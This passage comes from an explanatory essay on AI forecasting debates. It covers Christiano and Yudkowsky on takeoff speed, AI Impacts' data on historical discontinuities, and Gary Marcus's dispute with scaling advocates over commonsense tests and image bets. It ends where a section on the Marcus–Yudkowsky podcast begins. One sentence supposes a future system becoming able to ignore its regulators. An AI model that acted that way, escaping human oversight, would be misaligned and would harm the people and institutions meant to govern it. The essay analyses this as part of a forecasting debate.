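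In an exchange that Ngo and Yudkowsky include, Christiano adds that making something valuable usually takes "a lot of stuff". The more people have searched a field, he says, the more confident one can be that a large improvement will take a lot of work. He accepts that a single trick can transform an individual project. For example, a team whose network will not train may find that it suddenly works once they learn about batch normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a workable range. He thinks this happens all the time to individual projects, but not to the leading ones, which already use the known tricks.

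This argument depends on weaker systems already making money, which attracts the investment that keeps progress smooth. If they earned little, a small team could still find something large that everyone else had missed. Christiano guessed in 2021 that the world spent about $10 billion a year on AI research and development. He expected this to rise into the trillions, mostly in the hope of future profit, so anyone trying to leap ahead would be competing with an industry that had already invested trillions. He said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if total spending went from $100 billion over the field's whole history to $1 trillion in a single year, because the old trend would then no longer be a good guide.

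### Go, aeroplanes and the atomic bomb

*Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky*, a transcript from September 2021 that also includes the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, shows how Christiano and Yudkowsky interpreted the history of technology. Christiano expected AI to develop like early computers, cars, solar panels or genome sequencing, and understood Yudkowsky to be saying that it would be like nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky answered that one could as easily point to the Wright brothers' first aeroplane. Christiano replied that the aeroplane had to become much better before it was important, and that as it did, aviation became more like an industry. He thought this was closely connected to why so few people had been working on flight.

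They examined computer Go most closely, because Yudkowsky had cited AlphaGo as a break in the trend. Christiano measured the break in Elo points, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. Go programs had been gaining roughly 200 points a year. DeepMind's strongest version, from 2017, was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, which is 16 years of progress in five and put DeepMind 11 years ahead of the trend. Christiano subtracted at least two years for faster hardware and some more for a rating method that tends to exaggerate the gap. He had first estimated a lead of about five years, and he settled on ten after working through the figures.

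Christiano conceded that Go was a jump, but argued that it fitted his view. Few people had worked on Go before, mostly lone programmers, and DeepMind brought a large team and far more computation. Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had picked a measure afterwards that made the jump look predictable, but Christiano said the graph of past progress dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. Go therefore supports the claim that progress can jump in neglected fields, but it does not show that progress in crowded fields doesn't jump.

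The atomic bomb is harder for Christiano to explain, because explosives were not a neglected field. Armies had spent heavily on them for centuries. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* attributes the jump to physics. Nuclear reactions release around a hundred thousand times as much energy per kilogram as chemical ones, and even the weakest nuclear source is three orders of magnitude above the strongest chemical fuel. No amount of competition among makers of chemical explosives could have produced a bomb of intermediate power, because no material has an energy density between the two.

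Christiano calls nuclear weapons the biggest exception to his rule, and says they are close to the limit of what he finds plausible for AI. He notes that the United States accounted for about 35% of the world's spending on munitions when it built the bomb, so the breakthrough came from the largest investor. The project also took years and tens of billions of dollars in today's money. After a few more years and a few tens of billions more, he reckons, nuclear weapons became a significant but not insane improvement in destruction per dollar. The jump is much smaller when cost is counted, but the gap in the physics remains, and the core of generality is in effect a claim that designs for minds have a similar gap. Christiano's argument from investment can make such a gap look unusual but cannot rule it out.

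### How often technologies jump

The historical record partly shows how unusual such a jump would be. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* looked for past jumps and measured each one by how many years early it came. If the longest bridge in the world has been getting 5 metres longer each year and a new one adds 100 metres, the new bridge represents 20 years of progress at once. The project called a jump robust if it clearly broke with the past trend. It counted a jump of 10 to 100 years as moderate and one of 100 years or more as large. By this measure, Christiano's final estimate for Go is just on the edge of a moderate discontinuity.

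The researchers made 21 case studies and examined 38 related trends. Twenty of the trends contained at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress, and 15 contained a large one. There were 88 jumps in total, 39 of them large. Many of these were doubtful, often because the records before the jump were thin. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), the project's summary, counts ten events that clearly brought more than a century of progress at once on some measure, including the first transatlantic telegraph and the first nuclear weapons. A project page last updated in 2021 (AI Impacts, 2015) adds 53 events that were smaller or less clear.

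The project was looking for jumps, so the fact that more than half of the trends had one is less support for Yudkowsky than it seems. *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* quotes the project's brief, which asked people to find technologies that might have caused a discontinuity and listed candidates that others had already proposed. Discover reports that AI Impacts paid bounties of $50 to $500 for examples.

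To see how much this matters, imagine 1,000 important trends of which 20 have ever jumped. People remember the 20, and they also suggest 18 that turn out on inspection to be smooth. A study of those 38 trends finds that 53% of them jumped, while the true figure is 2%. Nobody has a complete list of technological trends, so nobody can make this correction with real numbers, but the direction of the error is plain. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* puts the general rate of large discontinuities as low. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is the usual name for an AI with general intelligence.)

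That judgement leaves out measures that start at zero, which the project deals with separately. One example is the distance people can fly in a powered aircraft, which was zero until someone built one that flew. Every such measure has a moment when it first rises above zero, so these beginnings are common. The low rate is the relevant one if AI already has a little general intelligence, but we can infer much less from it if AI has none yet, as Ruthenis believes.

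The totals also mix crowded fields with neglected ones, and Christiano's claim is only about crowded fields. He accepts the printing press as a real jump, and thinks it was possible partly because so little effort had gone into copying books. By his estimate, Europe was producing about 50,000 manuscripts a year at the time with about 25,000 person-years of labour. A better test of his claim would sort the trends by how much people had been spending to improve them and check whether the jumps cluster where spending was low. Even without the doubtful cases, though, the totals do show that a jump in some technical measure is not extremely rare.

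### Is smoothness only an assumption?

Yudkowsky called *Takeoff Speeds* "one very long filibuster". He thought it assumed smooth progress throughout, including in its reply about chimpanzees. He said someone could write the opposite essay, treating a fast takeoff as the default and finding possible holes in every argument for a slow one.

Christiano replied that the default rests on cases. He said that he and others had looked at all the examples they could find, and he asked Yudkowsky for any technology other than nuclear weapons with the kind of discontinuous impact he was describing. Yudkowsky had named several candidates in his commentary, including AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which far outdid what specialists expected. Christiano did not know what AlphaFold 2 was good for and guessed that its value was fairly small. He was judging economic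 impact, while Yudkowsky was judging capability. AlphaFold 2 is a reasonable example of a jump in capability but a poor example of a jump in economic impact, and Christiano has the stronger argument about impact. On capability, there have been ten clear jumps of over a century's worth of progress, enough that anyone who presumes smooth progress needs to defend that presumption in each case.

Yudkowsky also doubted that investors have as much foresight as the argument requires. That September, share prices were swinging over the troubles of Evergrande, a heavily indebted Chinese property developer that he had been reading about for weeks. If professional investors react late to a company in the news, he asked, why expect them to pay for early AI on time? The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a share price can change in a second when opinion changes, whereas a technology has to be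 built. But it does challenge Christiano's assumption that people will fund the weaker system before the stronger one exists. By 2021 they were doing so, and Christiano noted that AI companies were already raising tens of billions of dollars.

### Would useful AI show up in world output?

Yudkowsky's most practical objection was that constraints in the economy would prevent weaker AI from having the effects Christiano expects. He said that designing a vaccine can take a day but getting permission to sell it takes years, so an AI that designs one in an hour changes very little. Regulations limit the number of new houses whether people or robots build them. A driverless car that handles 99% of situations is "economically almost worthless" in existing cities, although someone could profit from it by building a new city with no other cars. Yudkowsky thinks world output stays on its trend because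 many separate bottlenecks hold it there.

Christiano answered that people are free to make more factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines. He said some governments will refuse to allow rapid building, but it is unlikely that all of them will. He also thought AI could earn a few hundred billion dollars a year just from what technology companies already spend on research and development.

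Yudkowsky granted that in a world with open borders and no limits on housing or medical supplies, AI might well double output before it became dangerous. His objection is about institutions and leaves open whether AI's abilities will rise smoothly, but it exposes a weakness in the doubling definition. AI could improve steadily for ten years while regulation kept most of it out of use, and then one system might become able to ignore the regulators. That would be a fast takeoff under the definition, even though the technology had improved steadily throughout.

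Christiano similarly accepts that a sudden takeoff would be very likely if people refused for a long time to let AI help with AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day changed their minds.

### What the years before superintelligence would look like

Yudkowsky also complained that the essay never describes the intermediate AI it depends on. In a dialogue he invented, a character called Simplicio insists that an AI able to double the world economy must come before full general intelligence. When asked what this AI is and why nobody manages to build full general intelligence in the meantime, Simplicio can only repeat that most technologies work this way.

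In conversation, Christiano predicted "crappy coding assistants", then slightly less crappy ones, which would speed up programming significantly long before the end. He expected AI to become gradually more useful for any given kind of work until it contributed as much as people did. Their combined contribution would then grow faster, because AI's contribution was growing faster and would now be the larger part. At a later stage, he expected companies such as Google to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research, and chip makers to expand so quickly that they drove up the prices of what they buy.

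This answers much of Yudkowsky's complaint, but it still does not explain why the last stage should take years. Christiano bases that claim on the rate of improvement just before AI overtakes people. If AI systems take about a year to become twice as useful, they should pass human researchers at about that pace, and he sees no reason for the doubling time to drop to seconds then. Yudkowsky doubted that anybody could measure such a rate, and asked what would go on the vertical axis of the graph. Christiano suggested how much computation a fixed task requires, or how good the results are for a fixed budget. He in turn asked for something Yudkowsky's view predicted before the end of the world, which led to the bets and forecasts of 2021 and 2022.

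### Continuity without the scaling hypothesis

Christiano's argument is easy to confuse with the scaling hypothesis, partly because the same people often hold both. Branwen's 2020 essay describes a weak and a strong form of the hypothesis. In the weak form, researchers still have to invent the parts of a general intelligence one at a time, using large amounts of computation to find each one. In the strong form, once researchers have a design they can enlarge and apply to almost anything, they only need to train bigger networks on more data. Sophisticated behaviour would then appear because it is the easiest way for a network to do well on so many tasks at once.

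Dario Amodei says he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis" at OpenAI in about 2017. In it, he argued that progress depends on a few ingredients, chiefly computation, data and a training objective that keeps working at larger scales, and that clever techniques matter much less than people think.

These are answers to the sufficiency question, and someone who accepts them can still expect jumps. Kaplan and colleagues, whose scaling laws are the best evidence for the hypothesis, warned that smooth improvement in loss might hide sudden-looking changes in what a model can do. They compared it to economic growth, where you can't tell from a smooth total which inventions produced it. Capabilities that rise smoothly with computation will rise smoothly over time only if spending does too, so a decision to spend more can also produce a jump. When Yudkowsky asked how to measure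 the change from GPT-2 to GPT-3, Christiano remarked that spending 100 times more is a lot more money.

Progress can also stay continuous when the method changes. Engineers built computers from relays, then vacuum tubes, then transistors, then integrated circuits, and the cost of a calculation fell fairly steadily through these changes. AI could follow the same pattern, even if language models stop improving.

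The case for continuous progress depends on how good a new method is when it first appears. Christiano asked whether people build the first version before or after it would be "a really really big deal", and answered that they build it somewhat before. In *Takeoff Speeds* he said that researchers could probably already build a universal AI, one that would learn on its own and reach any level of ability given enough time. He thought they hadn't done so because it would be extremely slow and universality was not yet important to performance. Yudkowsky said he had no idea where this argument was heading. It seems to bear directly on the core of generality, because a capability that researchers can already build in a slow form does not have to arrive late as a missing ingredient.

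The difficulty is a hardware overhang, in which a new method appears after companies have already filled their data centres with chips. Its first serious version might then be a very big deal. Christiano's reasoning suggests that with so much money at stake, somebody would have tried a crude version on fewer chips years before. That is plausible if the method works a little at small scale, but the argument does not apply to a method that shows no results until it is large, because nobody would have had a reason to keep funding it.

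## Gary Marcus's case that scaling will not reach general intelligence

Christiano's argument about investment would still hold if language models stopped improving, because it applies to whatever method replaced them. Gary Marcus, by contrast, criticizes the current method itself. He thinks today's neural networks have a fault that he identified in the 1990s, and that more data and computation hide it but don't fix it.

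Marcus (2020), in *The Next Decade in AI*, calls his goal "robust" intelligence. A robust system would apply what it knows systematically and reliably to a wide range of problems, and transfer what it learns in one setting to another, as we expect of an ordinary adult. It would not have to be superhuman. He contrasts this with "pointillistic" intelligence, which gets many cases right but fails on others that look almost the same. One of his examples is a vision system that recognises school buses, but not a school bus lying on its side on a snowy road.

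### A rule that stops at the even numbers

Marcus's standard example is a small network with four input units and four output units, one of each for every digit of a binary number, and a layer of other units in between. It is trained on the inputs 0010, 1000, 1010 and 0100, and the correct output is always the same as the input. A person soon sees the rule, f(x) = x.

All four numbers are even, so they all end in 0. After training, the network also copies even numbers it has never seen, such as 1110 and 0110. But when the input is 1111, it typically outputs 1110, and for 0011 it outputs 0010.

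The way training adjusts the network explains the failure. For each example, the change to the weight w on a connection is

$$\Delta w = -\eta\,\delta\,x$$

where x is the signal entering the connection, δ measures how much the unit at the other end contributed to the error, and η is a small constant. The last input digit is always 0, so x is 0 and the weights leading from that digit never move from their random starting values. Meanwhile the last output unit learns to give 0 whatever the input. It has its own weights, so it gains nothing from what the other three output units have learned about copying.

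Marcus thinks human thought depends on rules over variables, which are placeholders that any value can fill. For example, a person who has grasped the rule for copying a digit from one place to another uses a variable to stand for whatever the digit is. He thinks such rules make out-of-distribution generalization reliable, meaning that people can perform well on cases unlike those they learned from.

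The example is only limited evidence against neural networks in general. "Copy the number" and "copy the first three digits, then write 0" fit the training examples equally well. People prefer the first because they expect all the digits to behave alike, and an engineer can build the same expectation into a network by making every position share one set of weights. Marcus says only that "some" designs have this problem. Language models share weights across positions in a text, and they can copy strings that nobody has written before. The model in Ruthenis's essay that worked out 3 + vulpnftj treated a made-up word much as a person treats a variable. Marcus therefore needs separate evidence that language models have the problem.

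### Why more data might only hide it

Suppose someone adds odd numbers to the training set, and the network then copies 1111 correctly. If the numbers have a fifth digit that was always 0 in training, the network will still fail to copy a 1 in that position. Each addition to the training set brings more cases inside the training range and raises the test score, but the network still has no rule for cases outside that range.

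In a closed domain this may not matter. A Go board has 361 points and the rules never change, so a program can practise until little is unfamiliar. Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argues in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods using more computation have always beaten methods that build in human knowledge. Marcus replies that Sutton took his examples from closed domains (games, object classification and speech recognition), whereas common sense is open-ended. His example is the Apollo 13 astronauts, who had to fix an air filter on a damaged spacecraft while they were running out of air, a problem that no training set could have included.

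Branwen's example of the table of sums leads to the opposite forecast, that a network gains more by switching to the rule as its training set becomes larger and more varied. Marcus's binary network had only four examples, so it had little to gain from switching. Marcus and Branwen disagree about whether broader training makes a network find the general procedure or only gives it more special cases, and researchers can test this.

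### What explicit symbols would add

Marcus wants a hybrid of neural networks and explicit rules, called neurosymbolic AI. It would repeatedly take in information, update an internal model of what exists and how things are related, and then reason from that model. Video games already do something like this by keeping a record of where each character is and what they are carrying, and updating it with every move.

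In one test, Marcus gave GPT-2 the text "There are six frogs on a log. Two leave, but three join", and GPT-2 put the number of frogs at seventeen. A symbolic program would store 6, subtract 2, add 3 and report 7, and the same steps would work for six hundred frogs.

The hard part is translating the English sentence into those steps. Classical AI researchers wrote the necessary knowledge by hand, and Doug Lenat spent decades doing this for common sense. Neural networks handle ordinary language much better, which is why Marcus wants a hybrid of the two approaches. In 2022 he cited a small example, Jurassic-X, a system from the Israeli company AI21 that combines a language model with symbolic tools.

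### The tests of GPT-2 and GPT-3

Marcus tested GPT-2 in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, published in The Gradient in January 2020. He treated the model as a test of the idea, associated with the philosopher John Locke, that a mind can learn nearly everything from experience. He praised its fluency and its ability to stay on a topic, but said it did not understand what it was saying. GPT-2 scored about 20.6% on a pilot benchmark he had created. He concluded that the experiment had so far failed and that it was time to consider investing in other approaches.

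That August he and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, similarly doubted that its successor, GPT-3, was an important step towards general intelligence (Marcus and Davis, 2020, *GPT-3, Bloviator*). OpenAI had not given them access to the model, so they tested it through an acquaintance's account.

In June 2022 Scott Alexander tested a newer version of GPT-3 on some of their failed items and reported the results in *My Bet*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The table shows some of his results, along with the frog item from a rerun by Marcus and Davis.

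| Item | Earlier output | GPT-3 in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Two trophies on a table, then another: how many? | Five (GPT-2) | Three |
| One cookie on each of four plates: how many? | 24 (GPT-2) | 4 |
| Someone who grew up in Hamburg speaks fluent... | English (GPT-2) | German |
| Keys left in a pub: where are they now? | On an old genie in a tower in England (GPT-2) | In my purse |
| You drink cranberry juice with a teaspoon of grape juice in it | You are now dead (GPT-3, 2020) | You take a sip to see if the grape juice has ruined it |
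| Clothes left at the dry cleaner's: where are they? | I have a lot of clothes (GPT-3, 2020) | At the dry cleaner's |
| Six frogs, two leave, three join | Seven (GPT-3, 2020) | 5 |

By Alexander's count, the newer model correctly answered between five and seven of the nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, and four and a half of the six that GPT-3 had failed. He gave the half mark on a prompt about a lawyer whose suit is stained and who considers wearing a bathing suit to court. The model's answer was that this was a bad idea but that the lawyer might talk his way out of it.

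Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, objected that Alexander had tried only items the old model had failed, so he could find improvement but not deterioration. They reran nearly the whole set. GPT-3 had succeeded in 71 of 157 tests (45%) in 2020 and succeeded in 40 of 80 (50%) in 2022. They agreed that the newer model wandered less and made subtler errors, but saw only a slight improvement.

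They were right about Alexander's selection, but their own figures do not show much either. Treated as independent samples, the two runs are consistent with anything from a fall of about 9 percentage points to a rise of about 18. They also marked strictly. They failed one answer that sensibly suggested a customer with soup but no spoon ask the waiter for a spoon, because it added that he could ask for a fork.

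Neither comparison really tests the effect of size. The 2022 version differed from the 2020 one mainly because OpenAI had trained it further to follow instructions, and the company never announced that it was larger.

GPT-4 came out in March 2023. According to *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*, a LessWrong post, it answered all 15 items from Alexander's post correctly. Commenters objected that the questions were famous by then and were almost certainly in its training data. One replied that he had reworded a couple of them and GPT-4 did just as well. Another pointed out that the pages by Marcus and Alexander contain GPT-3's wrong answers, so a model that merely copied them would have repeated the mistakes, though this is less true of Alexander's page, which also prints many correct answers. Training on the questions probably helped GPT-4 with some items, but it is a poor explanation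 for the whole improvement.

### Brain size and the moving target

Alexander's post describes a cycle. A company releases a new model, and someone, usually Marcus, shows that it fails at trivial tasks and says those tasks require true intelligence. A year or two later a bigger model can do them, and the critics find slightly harder ones. Alexander said this did not prove Marcus wrong, but he expected the pattern to continue.

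Marcus answered within a day or so. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?* he accepted that the models had become more likely to answer any given question correctly. But he and Davis had used the questions as examples of broader classes of problem, such as physical reasoning, social reasoning and keeping track of objects. He argued that fixing individual examples does not fix the whole class, and he saw "zero qualitative change" in the systems' lack of any model of the world. He offered to bet that, if GPT-4 had basically the same architecture as GPT-3, he and Davis could find many such failures within a day of getting access to it. Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed.

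Alexander's second post, on Astral Codex Ten the same month, makes the stronger argument. He roughly estimates that the brain has 100 trillion parameters, though he admits this is "the irresponsible answer" because brains and networks do not correspond neatly. By that estimate, GPT-2 was 100,000 times smaller than a brain and could barely reason, while GPT-3 was about 1,000 times smaller than a brain and reasoned noticeably better. He finds it strange to conclude from this that no such network will ever match a brain.

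Alexander also put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73% against GPT-3's 63%. Five-year-olds have all the parts of an adult brain but use them less well. Alexander thinks the ability to model the world similarly grows out of pattern-matching as the patterns get deeper. Marcus objected that general AI should improve on people where they are weak, and that nobody would call a machine that makes arithmetic mistakes a success. That is a fair point about the goal, but the child's score still suggests that a mind can make these mistakes without lacking the mechanism that would prevent them.

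The brain-size argument undermines the conclusion Marcus drew in 2020. He called GPT-2 "a monumental experiment", but it was tiny compared with the models that followed, so its failures were weak evidence about them. But the argument gives no reason to think that a brain-sized model would succeed, and Alexander said he was close to 50–50 on his own theory.

The probabilities Marcus and Alexander gave were closer than their posts suggest. Alexander put 40% on general intelligence arriving with no further paradigm shift beyond the bare minimum needed to handle more than short pieces of text, which leaves 60% for a shift. Marcus, in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, put the need for one at 90%. They disagreed more about the remedy. Marcus thought it 80% likely that symbol manipulation would be needed, and took Alexander's figure to be 34%. He also objected to Alexander's suggestion that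 he had claimed proof, saying that he only weighed evidence. He cited BIG-bench, a large test of language models by 442 authors, which had just reported that some abilities improve with scale and others will need new approaches.

### The image bet

Alexander did make a bet that June, with a commenter called Vitor. The image models of 2022 could draw everything a prompt mentioned but often combined the parts wrongly. Vitor thought truly solving this would take something close to general intelligence, while Alexander expected slightly better models to manage it.

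They agreed on five prompts, including an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick and a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail. The best model available on 1 June 2025 would produce ten images for each. Alexander would win $100 if, for at least three of the prompts, one of the ten images was correct in every detail.

*Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, on Astral Codex Ten, reports a score of 0 out of 5 on the bet's prompts in June 2022. Three months later Alexander claimed victory with Google's Imagen, but professional data labellers gave it 1 out of 5. In January 2024 they gave DALL-E 3 a 2. On 1 June 2025, GPT-4o got all five right at the first attempt, and Branwen, whom the two had named as judge, agreed that Alexander had won. GPT-4o still could not quite manage a harder prompt that Alexander added, with a fox wearing lipstick, a basketball under its arm, a newspaper with a set headline,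 and a raven holding a key.

Marcus conceded the bet in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* but denied Alexander's claim that it proved AI had mastered combining parts into wholes. He argued that developers can train a model on any published prompt. He asked GPT-4o for five characters in a row on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear. It failed four times running. He admitted that it was markedly better than DALL-E 2 and that it correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub with a red basketball on top of a blue frisbee.

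The bet refutes Vitor's claim, at least for scenes of that complexity. It is weaker evidence against Marcus, who never said that those five prompts would stay unsolved, but it limits his class argument. The number of parts a model can combine rose over three years, and the new failures that Alexander and Marcus found come from prompts with many more parts. A model with no general ability to combine things should also fail on simple, unpublished scenes, but GPT-4o passed Marcus's own nightclub test.

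Another of Marcus's examples is also out of date. In 2022 he wrote that image models had trouble drawing a horse riding an astronaut. Willison (2026) shows an image from ChatGPT Images 2.0 in which a horse rides an astronaut, who rides a pelican, which rides a bicycle with a police car in pursuit. Somebody chose to share this one picture, so we can't tell from it how often the model fails.

### Has general intelligence already arrived?

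By 2026 Marcus was also arguing with people who thought AI had already reached general intelligence. In February, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a commentary in *Nature*, claimed that current language models are generally intelligent by reasonable standards. Eddy Keming Chen is a philosopher at the University of California San Diego.

Erika Johnson explains in the university's account that they do not require a system to be perfect or know everything, because no person is perfect or knows everything. They describe three levels of evidence. The lowest is holding an adequate conversation, and GPT-4.5 passed for human 73% of the time in a Turing test, more often than the real people did. The second is expert performance, such as gold-medal results at olympiads. They think the best models have reached both levels. The highest is revolutionary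 scientific discovery, which few humans reach.

They also reply to the complaint about world models. They say that having a world model requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. A reader quotes the passage in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, on the philosophy site Daily Nous.

Marcus answered in *Nature* with the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi and the behavioural scientist Valerio Capraro. He published a longer version, "Statistical approximation ≠ general intelligence", in his newsletter under the heading *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They say that Chen and his co-authors have weakened the definition of AGI. The term originally meant flexible competence in a wide range of environments, including new ones. A high score on a known test does not show such competence, especially when companies train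 their models on similar questions.

They also argue that different processes can produce the same behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including photographs they had never seen, but nobody concludes from this that pigeons reason flexibly. Their best evidence about language models comes from a comparison of how models and people judged the reliability of news sources. The final verdicts often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models often answered confidently. An average score would hide that difference, which matters to anyone who relies on the answers.

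The economic evidence in the article is weaker. It cites workplace studies from 2023, which predate the systems of 2026, and a forecast that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. But AI could be very capable and still have a small economic impact, as the argument between Ngo and Yudkowsky showed.

Tim Maudlin makes a purer version of the point about mechanism in the comments at Daily Nous. He argues that a table listing a good reply to every possible conversation would pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent. He concedes that the table would be larger than the visible universe but says this doesn't affect the principle. It does affect the comparison with real models, which are far too small to store every reply. They must work out a reply for most conversations, so the important question is how general their method is.

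Marcus is right that outputs alone do not settle whether a model understands, but most of his own evidence since 2020 comes from outputs. He takes a wrong answer as a sign that the model has no understanding, and a right one as a sign that its training data contained something similar. That is reasonable when testing whether a system applies a rule without exception, since one failure refutes the claim and no number of successes can prove it. It is much less reasonable if general intelligence comes in degrees, as it seems to in people.

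### LeCun and Sutskever

Several prominent builders of neural networks share Marcus's doubt that scaling will suffice, though for different reasons. When Marcus first complained about GPT-2's arithmetic in 2019, Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, dismissed the problem as a quirk of numbers. By May 2022, LeCun was saying that scale alone was unlikely to be enough and that a new discovery was needed, and Marcus said they were "in complete agreement" on that. After GPT-4 appeared, Marcus also endorsed LeCun's description of it as an "off-ramp" from the road to general intelligence.

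LeCun's main complaint is that language models learn from text. In his interview with Lex Fridman, he estimated that a language model trains on about 2 × 10¹³ bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read. He said that by the age of four, a child has been awake for 16,000 hours and has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, 50 times as much. He wants networks that learn how the world works from video and other sensory data and use what they learn to plan.

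In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus had doubted that giving GPT-2 sight would supply the internal models it lacked, and pointed out that blind children develop rich ones. Blind children still have touch, movement and hearing, so the example counts more against LeCun's figures for vision than against his general view.

Ilya Sutskever's doubts about scaling are more surprising, because in 2019 he told *The New Yorker* that with enough compute and data GPT-2 would "do amazing things". He also said a machine that could predict the next word perfectly would have the equivalent of understanding. Marcus replied that people understand sentences they could never have predicted. In a 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Sutskever said the age of scaling was giving way to a new age of research, because models generalise dramatically worse than people do. He compared them to a student who has practised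 competitive programming for 10,000 hours, and said another student who did well after 100 hours would probably have the better career.

Sutskever, who helped build the models, makes a criticism close to Marcus's complaint about narrow training. But he is looking for a better way to learn, and does not propose adding explicit symbols. If Sutskever or LeCun is right, scaling is not enough, as Marcus argues, but the remedy is not the one Marcus proposes. Marcus acknowledged in 2022 that he might be right that a shift was needed but wrong about what it would be.

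### What counts as "pure" scaling

Both sides can cite the changes companies have made to their systems since 2022 as support. A comment on Astral Codex Ten, apparently by Marcus, says his main claim in 2022 was that "pure scaling of training data" would not solve hallucinations (confident false statements) and reasoning, and that this still seems true. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, a LessWrong post from February 2025, replies that reasoning models are still fundamentally language models, "just with a bunch of extra reinforcement learning".

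Code execution is the clearest case in Marcus's favour. A model asked to copy binary numbers can write a program that returns its input x, and an ordinary interpreter will run it correctly on odd numbers, even numbers and numbers a thousand digits long. The x in that program is a variable in the sense Marcus meant. In 2022 he said that using a language model as one component of a system with symbolic parts should count as a paradigm shift, and a model with a code interpreter seems to fit that description. Still, the program comes from the network, which learned from data what to write.

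Reasoning training is harder to classify. Developers have a model write out its working at length and reward it when the final answer is correct. The network is still a transformer, the design GPT-3 used, and nobody gives it rules for arithmetic or physics. But the goal of training has changed from predicting text to getting answers right, and in mathematics and programming a conventional symbolic program often checks those answers. The result is more than a larger GPT-3, but well short of the structured models of the world that Marcus said were indispensable. Any improvement this training makes to a model's reasoning without tools counts against him.

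The bets of 2022 don't resolve this. Alexander bet against any further paradigm shift but made an exception for "actuators", parts that let a system act on the world. He could call a code interpreter an actuator, while Marcus could call it the symbolic half of a hybrid. Companies now publish little about how they build their models, so outsiders often cannot tell what produced an improvement. Marcus made that complaint about GPT-4, but anyone who credits the improvement to scale faces the same problem.

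### What would refute him

In 2022 Marcus promised to post a video admitting he was wrong if a "GPT-10", like GPT-3 in every way except size, could read whole novels, watch whole films and answer subtle questions about the characters. Companies are unlikely to build such a model now, because they improve their training methods and add tools as they add computation. General intelligence could therefore arrive without refuting him, if its makers had changed something besides scale.

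His newer prediction is easier to check. In July 2025 he found half a dozen failures in GPT-4o in less than an hour, all of which a teenager would notice. He predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027, because of limits inherent in language models. But a determined critic can find strange failures in people too, so the prediction could come true even if models had become as reliable as adults.

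A fairer test would use new questions from one of Marcus's classes, such as keeping track of objects, written after the model was trained. Adults would answer the same questions, and the model would be tested with and without its tools. If the model matched the adults without tools, even on questions with unfamiliar wording and longer chains of events, it would be hard to argue that it lacked the relevant rule. If such changes sharply lowered its score but barely affected the adults' scores, Marcus would have evidence that his individual examples cannot provide.

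Some research already bears on whether the failures are as erratic as he says. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) describes work in *Nature* that predicts each model's results on unfamiliar tasks from an "ability profile" of that model. The researchers found that AI can reason only up to a point, and that claims about its reasoning conflicted because they came from tests that demanded very different levels of the same abilities. If failures follow difficulty that closely, they look more like the limits of a weak general intelligence than the random gaps of a pointillistic one. This would not tell us whether scaling alone can raise those limits to the human level.

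## Where Yudkowsky and Marcus agree and disagree

Marcus and Yudkowsky argued about language models on the podcast *Conversations with Coleman* in July 2023, four months after GPT-4 came out. The writer Coleman Hughes hosted. Aaronson, who was on leave from his university to work at OpenAI, also took part and published the transcript.

### GPT-4 and the seven-year-old

Marcus said the core of general intelligence is the ability to deal flexibly with new problems, and that current systems could do this only "a little bit". His main example was chess. GPT-4 had been trained on the rules and a great many games, and it played acceptably for about 15 moves, while it could rely on memorized openings. After that it played badly and often made illegal moves. He also complained that any biography it wrote would include invented facts.

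Yudkowsky largely agreed. He thought it "pretty unambiguous" that GPT-4 was in some sense dumber than a teenager, and said it did no better than a seven-year-old on a broad range of problems. But he was warier of individual examples, because a critic can always pick something that people are unusually good at.

Hughes objected that he would much rather have GPT-4's help than a smart 14-year-old's in writing a newspaper opinion piece. Marcus answered that the model could piece such an article together from similar ones, and that Hughes might change his mind if he chose a topic with nothing to copy from. Yudkowsky answered that Hughes was doing the hard parts himself, and that people doing a sum would also rather have a calculator than another person. Yudkowsky's answer is stronger because it doesn't depend on what the training data contains, which outsiders can't check.

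Yudkowsky then changed the subject, saying that this argument had "no natural endpoint". He expected people to debate for longer and longer whether AI was still dumber than they were. At some point they would start debating whether it was smarter, and those debates would get shorter until the answer was obvious, though he suspected that everybody would be dead before then.

Nobody asked either man directly whether scaling would be enough. Yudkowsky saw "no obvious blocking point" ahead and didn't name a missing component. He said nobody understood how fast capabilities would increase beyond GPT-4. Marcus didn't think GPT-5 would be anything like general intelligence. He said that some qualitative change might make AI dangerous in the way Yudkowsky feared, but that we have "no clue" what it would be. This is surprising because he had argued for explicit symbols for more than twenty years.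 In this conversation he recommended symbols mainly as a way to control AI. He called language models a "blind alley" for alignment because nobody can put explicit constraints into them.

### One try or many

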